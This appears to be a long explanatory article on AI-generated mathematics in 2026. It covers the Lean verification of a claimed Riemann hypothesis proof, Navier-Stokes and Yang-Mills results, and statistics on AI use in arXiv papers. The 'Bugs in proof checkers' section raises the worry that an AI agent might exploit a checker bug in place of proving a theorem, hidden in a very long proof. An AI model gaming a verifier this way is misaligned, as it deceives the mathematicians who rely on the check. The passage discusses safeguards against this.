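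2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would add a wave that rises above this limit somewhere in a late enough window. There are therefore no such zeros.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs. If there is one with real part 0.4, there is another with real part 0.6. Since none lie to the right of 1/2, none lie to the left either.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives Tao's first impression that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory and symmetry.

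### The four checks

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: does the formal statement match the theorem, does the code compile, does it prove that statement and not an altered one, and is the proof valid or does it exploit a bug in the checking software? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" in it.

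#### The statement

Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement. With comments added, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- where zeta equals 0,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- except -2, -4, -6, …
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and except 1,
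    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- the real part of s is 1/2
```

The statement makes an exception for s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a journal article published sixteen months before the proof. Experts in number theory had therefore examined the wording long before anyone could have been tempted to change it to fit a proof.

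Few large proofs have such a convenient statement. The definitions needed to understand the classification theorem for finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also reports that around 38 of the 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release lack a statement of their paper's main theorem.

#### Compilation

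Andrew Sutherland of MIT, working with Claude Code, compiled all 175,187 modules (separate files of code) without errors. According to his log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the compilation finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared the compiled Mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, which rules out any change to Mathlib's definitions in the submission. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

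Compiling code on this scale takes a large computer. Buzzard's own machine soon ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

#### Comparison with Mathlib

Lean users then wrote a short file that contains the five statements, imports only Mathlib, and has `sorry` in place of each proof. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of the con-leche checker, confirmed that the statements in this file were the same as those of Alpöge's theorems. Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.

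#### Validity of the proof

To answer the last question, Sutherland exported the proof from Lean as plain data, about 62 gigabytes when unpacked. Malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not affect a program that reads only this data. Several checkers then went through every step.

| Check on 20 November | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
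| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 processor threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | No verdict yet at 22:05 UTC | Still running |

Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one type of definition in it, but the newer version did. Lean's own kernel was slow on the exported proof because it uses only one thread, but the joint statement the next day listed it among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

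Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks from Alpöge's original archive. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they all finished without errors on 21 November.

### How long a human check would take

Reading 17 million lines of Lean at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. The fastest checker took three and a quarter minutes. The Lean users spent a day, most of it on compiling, exporting, comparing and repeating.

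Nobody would read a proof that way, so ordinary refereeing is a fairer comparison. Checking a major proof usually takes months, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). For example, on the same day that Alpöge's proof appeared, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

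Those reports also need checking. Calegari doubts the draft for other reasons, but gives the AI reviews little weight because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. By the end of that first day, two independent checkers had accepted a proof of 17 million lines, while an expert still could not vouch for 940 pages of prose after months of work on them.

### Bugs in proof checkers

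Lean's kernel is small, but a bug in it could in principle make it accept a false proof. Lean users have therefore long recommended running several independently written checkers, since two of them are unlikely to have the same bug. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recalls that this worked well for years and that people found very few serious bugs.

In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a short burst of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Meanwhile, AI systems were producing proofs too long for anyone to inspect. Some people worried that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but a 17-million-line proof would be an easy place to hide such an exploit.

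The Lean community encouraged more people to write checkers, and its public comparison site now lists 36. More checkers reduce the risk of a shared bug in the code. They don't help if the rules of Lean's logic are faulty, because every checker follows those rules.

A formally verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, deals with both problems. The basic idea is to interpret everything in Lean as a set. If the checker replaces one expression with another, both must stand for the same set, and if it assigns a type to an object, the object's set must be a member of the type's set. Breitner began in July 2026 with a program that justified each step this way while it ran, but the extra work made it too slow. Con-leche instead has one general proof that covers every run, so it can check a theorem at full speed. Breitner had only just finished it when Alpöge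 released his code.

Con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, both accepted the proof. Their guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as does almost all of mathematics. It also depends on the computers having run correctly, and the many repetitions on different machines are evidence that they did. An error in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore much less likely than one in a typical refereed paper.

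### A proven theorem that nobody could explain

Specialists could not follow Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and these now hold without the assumption wherever the version that Alpöge proved is enough. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised hypothesis is true, so the test is now known to be always right. Number theorists also hoped that a proof would give them methods for other problems, but they cannot take methods from code that they don't understand.

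Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and argues that Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. Calegari at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

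One of Calegari's readers raised the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted although no one person understands the whole proof. The comparison helps Alpöge only partly, because about a hundred mathematicians wrote that proof and each part had at least one author who could answer questions about it. Alpöge admits that he could not yet answer questions about much of his own proof.

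Calegari's case for releasing the proof is the stronger one. Keeping it private would have left others working on a solved problem, which was Buzzard's concern about OpenAI's results. It would also have kept the proof from the specialists most able to explain it. Alpöge presented the code as something he still had to understand and write up, so he was not claiming that he could already explain the proof.

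### Towards a readable proof

On 21 November, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. A 265-page version followed the next day. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. The guide is therefore most complete on the steps already familiar to experts, and the new part of the argument is still mostly in Lean.

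On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the Lean proof with the same five theorems. It comes in a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, which is less than half a percent of the original's line count. Six checkers accepted the compact edition the next day, in a run of about five hours. At ten seconds a line, reading the longer edition would take some 830 hours, or about half a working year.

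Much of the original's length was therefore unnecessary. Alpöge had predicted large simplifications, but a shorter formal proof is not yet an explanation, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how many new ideas a reader must absorb. By 1 December number theorists were giving talks about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expected it to take years to extract the ideas. The first two weeks suggest that shortening the code may go much faster than that, but it is too early to tell how long it will take to understand the proof.

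### Navier–Stokes and the statement problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems was the open question of whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning the equations break down after a finite time, typically because the speed at some point becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Liu puts the Lean proof at about 230,000 lines and credits it to a large swarm of agents.

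The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, which is why many reports treated the problem as solved. Specialists care more about a fluid with no external force, and Liu notes that they expected the forced version to be much easier. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) mention in *After Math* that the announcement also started a dispute over credit.

Hours earlier, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released related results on forced fluids, building on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao describes the approach, one starts with a flow and keeps adding small, rapidly varying ripples to it. The larger motion amplifies each set of ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow just before blowup, then amplifies the next, finer set in the same way.

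Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean's new role in this race as a timestamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow. Buckmaster had held back one result because the Lean check had not finished.

A timestamp of this kind is only as good as the formal statement, and statements about fluids are hard to get right. If someone formalizes blowup as "there is a smooth flow whose speed becomes infinite in finite time", the proof is trivial. All the fluid in infinite space can move in one direction at speed 1/(1 − t), with a pressure chosen to produce this acceleration. This flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force and becomes infinitely fast at t = 1. Mathematicians exclude it by requiring finite total energy. If the formal statement omitted that condition, the kernel would correctly accept the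 trivial proof.

This example is invented and is not the complaint about OpenAI's proof. Liu reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and refers to the paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. Torres summarises that paper as showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Only the first objection puts the theorem itself in doubt. The second means that the written argument has not been checked. Neither problem arises for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it uses a statement already in Mathlib and has no written version.

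### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann hypothesis proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof of blowup without any outside force. According to Tao, the blowup proof first uses a computer to find an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

If each repetition is half the size of the last, the equations make it four times as quick. When the first cycle takes one second, all of them together take

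1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

The speed doubles with each cycle, so it grows without limit before the 4/3 seconds are over.

The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but checking is much further behind than for the Riemann hypothesis. When Liu wrote about it later in November, no outsider had checked it and the numerical part had not been released. Outsiders therefore could not yet go through Buzzard's questions as they had for the Riemann hypothesis.

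It is nevertheless easier to understand. Tao ranked three of that day's results by how well people had understood them. He put a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, first. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it up for human readers and formalized it in Lean. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy is clear but the paper still needs a proper rewrite. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last, even though it had received the most thorough computer check.

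In early September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had used Navier–Stokes to explain why this order matters. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can do, so an answer to the blowup question would not change those simulations much. In his view, the problem was valuable mainly because solving it should produce ideas for the next problems. He feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could remove the reason to work on it without supplying those ideas.

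### Yang–Mills and the choice of axioms

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory has a "mass gap" (that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero), was still open in late November.

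The Yang–Mills problem is harder to state correctly than the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line once the zeta function is defined. Solving the Yang–Mills problem requires constructing a whole physical theory, with properties at least as strong as those in certain standard lists of axioms. Lean can confirm that an object has the properties written in the code, but someone who knows the physics and the mathematics must decide whether an object with those properties counts as quantum Yang–Mills theory.

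## How much faster mathematics as a whole has become

Proofs of famous conjectures are a tiny part of mathematics. Mathematicians post almost 6,000 papers a month on arXiv, the public server where they share work before journals review it, and most of these papers answer questions that only a few specialists ask. Measuring whether mathematics as a whole has become faster would require comparing how many hours people spend on a typical result now and a few years ago. Nobody appears to collect such figures, so the evidence comes from counting papers and solved problems.

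### AI use in 32,944 papers

The largest count comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey by Jin, Ke and Sui of all 32,944 papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 that listed mathematics among their subject categories. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about whether the authors said they had used AI, and for what. It had to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation. The model only had to find and classify the authors' statements, which is easier than judging mathematics. Volunteers were still checking a sample of the answers by hand when the survey came out, so the model's error rate is unknown.

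| Month in 2026 | Papers | Disclose any AI use | AI contributed to the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

By August, AI had contributed to the mathematics in one paper in seven, ten times the share in March.

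Over the whole period, 3,575 papers disclosed some use of AI. The most common use was for wording and formatting (2,108 papers), followed by code and computation (1,229). AI contributed to the mathematics in 1,712 papers, usually by constructing some or all of a proof (1,225). Formalization or checking was reported in 427 papers, and help with formulating the problem in 146. A paper can count in several categories. The 1,712 papers have 2,764 authors. Of these authors, 84% appear on only one of the papers, and one appears on 20.

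Epoch AI's total is similar, but its estimate of how much AI contributed is lower. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports a rise from 4% in April to 25% in August, with only 6% crediting AI with a substantial research contribution. Jin and colleagues' figure of 14% is presumably higher because they include any part AI played in a proof. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine, which links to Epoch AI's data.

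True use is probably higher. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine of long, technical papers outside their authors' expertise that show typical signs of bad AI writing and never mention AI. A count by hand gives an idea of how much could be missing. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, went through the 152 papers posted in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September:

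| Statement in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| No AI used | 6 |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 |

Between 40% and 96% of the papers used AI, depending on how many of the 85 without a statement on AI use did so. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors, about 300 people, to ask for a statement. He had received 33 replies when he published the count, and several respondents had promised to add one.

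### More papers

The share of authors who disclose AI use can rise because more of them use it or because more of them admit to it. In June, halfway through the survey period, the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians to disclose their use. Using AI also does not necessarily save time. A paper that credits ChatGPT with correcting its English counts the same as one whose main theorem a model proved. An author who does save time may spend it on a harder theorem or lose it checking a faulty argument.

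The number of papers is a more direct measure of output. The survey's figures imply about 170 papers a day in March and 224 in August, a rise of 32%. Papers that disclosed AI use rose from 8 a day to 54, while the others rose only from 162 to 170. This looks like extra output, but it may partly reflect the time of year, and papers vary in how much work they contain. Some of the new papers may also be the long manuscripts that Bloom complained nobody has read.

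Before the summer there was little sign of faster output. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed data from arXiv, including the full text of about 70,000 papers in mathematics, computer science, economics and the natural sciences. By June, the number of papers outside AI research was growing only slightly faster than before. Papers in mathematics and other theoretical subjects contained no more theorems than before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Authors who had been posting papers since before 2020 appeared on more papers each year, but this was because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase disappeared.

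Brand also looked at whether proofs had improved. If authors were checking their proofs with AI before posting them, a good model should find fewer mistakes in recent papers. Brand had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs, and it found, if anything, more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones, including algebra slips that AI could easily have caught. He did not confirm the errors by hand. The most likely explanation he offers is that many authors were not yet using AI this way. His data stop before the growth that the arXiv survey recorded.

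### Erdős problems solved per month

Bloom's website has a longer record, but only for one collection of problems. From October 2025 to early February 2026, problems were marked as solved at about 4.5 times the earlier rate, with help from AI tools.

The burst did not last. Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved problems in August 2026, and the snapshot of 17 October has 576. That increase of 11 in about two months is roughly the same rate as before October 2025.

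The problem numbers give a rough figure for the months in between. The site had a page for problem 1102 by October 2025, and 685 problems were open at the end of that month. If the numbers have no gaps, at least 1,102 − 685 = 417 problems were already solved. The number of solved problems therefore rose by at most 565 − 417 = 148 over the next ten months. The number of problems that went from open to solved is lower if Bloom added any that already had solutions.

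| Period | Problems marked solved | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | 5.6 |
| October 2025 to early February 2026, with help from AI | About 100 | 25 |
| November 2025 to August 2026 | At most 148 | At most 15 |
| August to 17 October 2026 | 11 | 4 to 7 |

Many of the solutions were rediscoveries of old ones. In the June 2026 counts from Tao's register, 101 of the 254 entries other than formalizations, or about 40%, were literature searches or AI solutions with a comparable one already in print. Reducing the 15 solutions a month by 40% leaves about 9 new ones. This correction is crude because some entries record only partial results and the 254 exclude standalone AI solutions.

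An unknown number of the 111 earlier changes were also rediscoveries. If none were, the rate of new solutions rose by a factor of 1.6, from 5.6 a month to 9. If 40% were, it rose by a factor of 2.7. Both factors are well below 4.5, and both use the largest possible total for the ten months.

The corrected rate still depends on how much effort people put into the problems. Far more people, and several companies, worked on the list after October 2025 than before, and they probably solved the easiest problems first. Each solution also counts equally, however long it took.

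### The missing experiment

To measure the speedup directly, researchers could give mathematicians similar research problems, let half of them use AI, and time everyone. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would be hard to run because research problems vary greatly in difficulty, and timing someone on a problem they have already solved would not be a fair comparison.

Reports about particular systems describe what people achieved with them, not how much faster they worked. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind workbench in which mathematicians direct several AI agents. In early tests it helped researchers solve open problems and find overlooked papers, but without a comparison group, these successes cannot show how much time the researchers saved. Liu lists research problems that took AI agents from 44 minutes to about five days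 to solve, but these are computing times, and nobody knows how long a person would have taken.

Individual mathematicians' estimates suggest large time savings on particular tasks. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a computation in the Monster group, an enormous algebraic object. ChatGPT produced a more intricate version of an existing algorithm, and the computation then took 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster. The article's author, who had been working on the same project with colleagues, thinks they would have needed months to develop the method themselves. The 43 hours cover only running the computation, so they can't be compared with those months to calculate a speedup.

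AI may also save mathematicians a lot of time on learning. The mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* most often used AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face the prospect of reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help.

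AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have left undone. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) writes that he has begun to use years of notes on ideas he had saved for later. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof. Researchers running a timing study would have to decide how to count projects like these, which might never have started without AI.

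### When only part of the work becomes faster

Large savings on some tasks can still leave the whole job only a little faster. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large s is, the result stays below 1/(1 − p). If AI did half of the work instantly, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

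Take an invented project of 100 hours, in which AI does its share 100 times faster:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours if checking is automatic | Hours if a person must read the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the result | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking it | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Searching the literature and writing the paper | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 20.8 | 50.5 |

If the result is a construction that a program can test, AI speeds up both finding and checking, so p is 0.8:

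1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8.

If the result is a prose proof, only the finding becomes faster, so p is 0.5:

1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.0.

A better model would hardly change either figure. Even with an infinitely fast model, they would rise only to 5 and 2.

The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that the model's first proof is correct. In the second round of First Proof, 17 of 39 answers passed, so the referees read about 2.3 answers for each success. At 30 hours per answer, checking would take 69 hours and the whole project 90, only 1.1 times as fast as without AI. Wrong proofs may take less time to reject, but if only one answer in three were correct and each took the full 30 hours, the project would be slower than without AI. With automatic checking, wrong answers use only computing time.

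The person who saves time finding a proof may also not be the one who has to check it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) is part of a series on this imbalance, in which papers have become easy to produce but remain laborious to referee. OpenAI's October release put the burden of checking on a whole field at once.

The formula also limits how much AI can have sped up mathematics as a whole. In August, AI contributed to the mathematics in 14% of papers. Suppose these papers would have taken 14% of the field's working hours without AI, and AI halved that time. Mathematics as a whole would then be 1/(0.86 + 0.07) ≈ 1.08 times as fast. If AI had reduced that time to zero, the figure would be 1.16.

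The number of papers per day had risen by 32% since March, more than those papers could explain. The rest must have other causes, such as undisclosed AI use, new authors, shorter papers or the time of year. If AI now halved the time for half of all papers, mathematics would be 1.33 times as fast. But the half of papers that disclosed AI use in November includes some where AI only tidied the prose, so the true gain is probably smaller.

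### How people's work has changed

Many young mathematicians have found the change discouraging. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results:

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
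|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| Finding a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |

If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 of them would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

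Even so, more than 60% of those who use AI for research buy their own subscriptions, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the competition to publish. The organisers planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to other universities, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who doubt they will stay have also not necessarily decided to leave. But if many do leave, fewer people will be available to read and explain proofs, which is the part of the work that AI has sped up least.

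Some established mathematicians have changed what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer works on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. But he expects many, maybe most, good mathematicians to use AI. Tao has also stepped back from the website's community to concentrate on other work. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

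Wouter van Doorn says that current AI systems have made him more productive, although he does not "hold a candle" to them. In 2024 he took six months off from his customer-service job to do mathematics while he was still better at it than AI. He says his own final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. He used to struggle with problems alone, but now people write to him with ideas and ask him to join them.

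Alon and van Doorn agree about what AI can do, but they want different things from the problems. Alon's decision also affects the solution rate. When AI solves a problem that a specialist would otherwise have solved, the count goes up by one, but the only gain to mathematics is having the solution sooner.

### Rules for disclosure

The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for anything they publish with its help, and credit the people whose work a result builds on. Giving credit is difficult when a model reproduces an idea from its training data without citing a source. The Aperiodical also reports that arXiv bans authors for one year if they post text with clear evidence that they did not check a model's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

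Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by". That person must state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it they understand. The answer about understanding is useful because no other regular count distinguishes results that somebody understands from those that somebody has only posted. Both answers depend on the contributor's honesty.

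OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Timothy Gowers questioned whether the declaration's principle fits every case. He thinks nobody should receive credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, even though the model used difficult mathematics that people had produced.

De Bie recommends that authors name the models they used, say which theorem or lemma each one helped with, and disclose any funding or early access from AI companies. He also wants authors to state when they used no AI, which only six of his 152 papers did. Kretschmer's essay begins with such a disclosure, listing the four jobs he gave to GPT-5.6 Sol. Springer plans to require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. If other publishers follow, disclosure rates will rise even if AI use doesn't, so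 comparisons with the 2026 figures will need care.

### Why some fields use AI more than others

The arXiv survey found large differences between fields. The table includes combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks, and partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or fluid speed vary in space and time.

| Field | Papers | AI contributed to the mathematics | AI used only for other tasks, such as language or code |
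|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.9% | 6.4% |

How easy results are to check would explain the top and bottom of the table fairly well. A short program can test a network or an arrangement of points, so a mathematician can let a model make hundreds of wrong guesses. A theorem about differential equations usually needs a chain of estimates that hold for every function of some kind, and a reader has to check each estimate. Algebraic geometry fits this explanation less well. Its proofs often depend on long chains of abstract definitions, yet the share of papers AI contributed to was three times as large as in differential equations.

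About 25% of the papers in which AI contributed to the mathematics report formalization or verification, and the share is the same in combinatorics (99 of 397) as in differential equations (17 of 67), so easy checking with Lean cannot be the main reason for these differences. Gaps in Mathlib are also a poor explanation, because three-quarters of these papers report no formalization or verification. Any advantage from easy checking must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as small computer tests and arguments short enough to read quickly. The papers with a mathematical contribution from AI are about 11% shorter than average, which is consistent with this.

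General habits of using and disclosing AI explain part of the gap. Combinatorialists are also 2.6 times as likely as specialists in differential equations to report using AI only for tasks such as language and code, perhaps because they use AI more for everything or are more open about it. But they are 5.3 times as likely to report that AI contributed to the mathematics, so these habits leave a factor of about two unexplained. The difference between numerical analysts and number theorists is even harder to explain this way. Numerical analysts report the minor uses more often, perhaps because they write more code, but report mathematical contributions only a quarter as often.

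The amount of training data, measured by the number of papers in each field, is not a good explanation, because people post nearly as many papers about differential equations as about combinatorics. The kind of data may matter more. International Olympiad problems, on which AI companies have long tested their models, come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and have short statements and answers that are easy to mark. A model trained on such problems may do better in neighbouring areas of research, so easy checking could have helped during training even when a research proof is slow to check. This would make it hard to separate the effect of training data from the effect of easy checking.

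Combinatorics and number theory also have a ready supply of problems. Bloom's website lists hundreds of short questions that a person with no specialist training can paste into a chatbot. Differential equations have no equally popular list. Jin and colleagues found that combinatorics had by far the most named open problems in papers with AI contributions, but they say they cannot determine from their data which explanation is right.

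Some of the differences between fields may also be temporary. Over the whole survey period, AI contributed to the mathematics in 5.6% of papers in representation theory, the abstract study of symmetry. In De Bie's count for one week in September, 25 of 76 papers (33%) reported such a contribution. He included papers from other fields that were also listed under representation theory, and may have counted more generously, but the gap is large enough to suggest rapid growth in a subject where few results can be checked by running a program. A fairer test of whether AI contributes more where results are easy to check would compare papers within one field whose main result is an explicit example with those that prove a general theorem.
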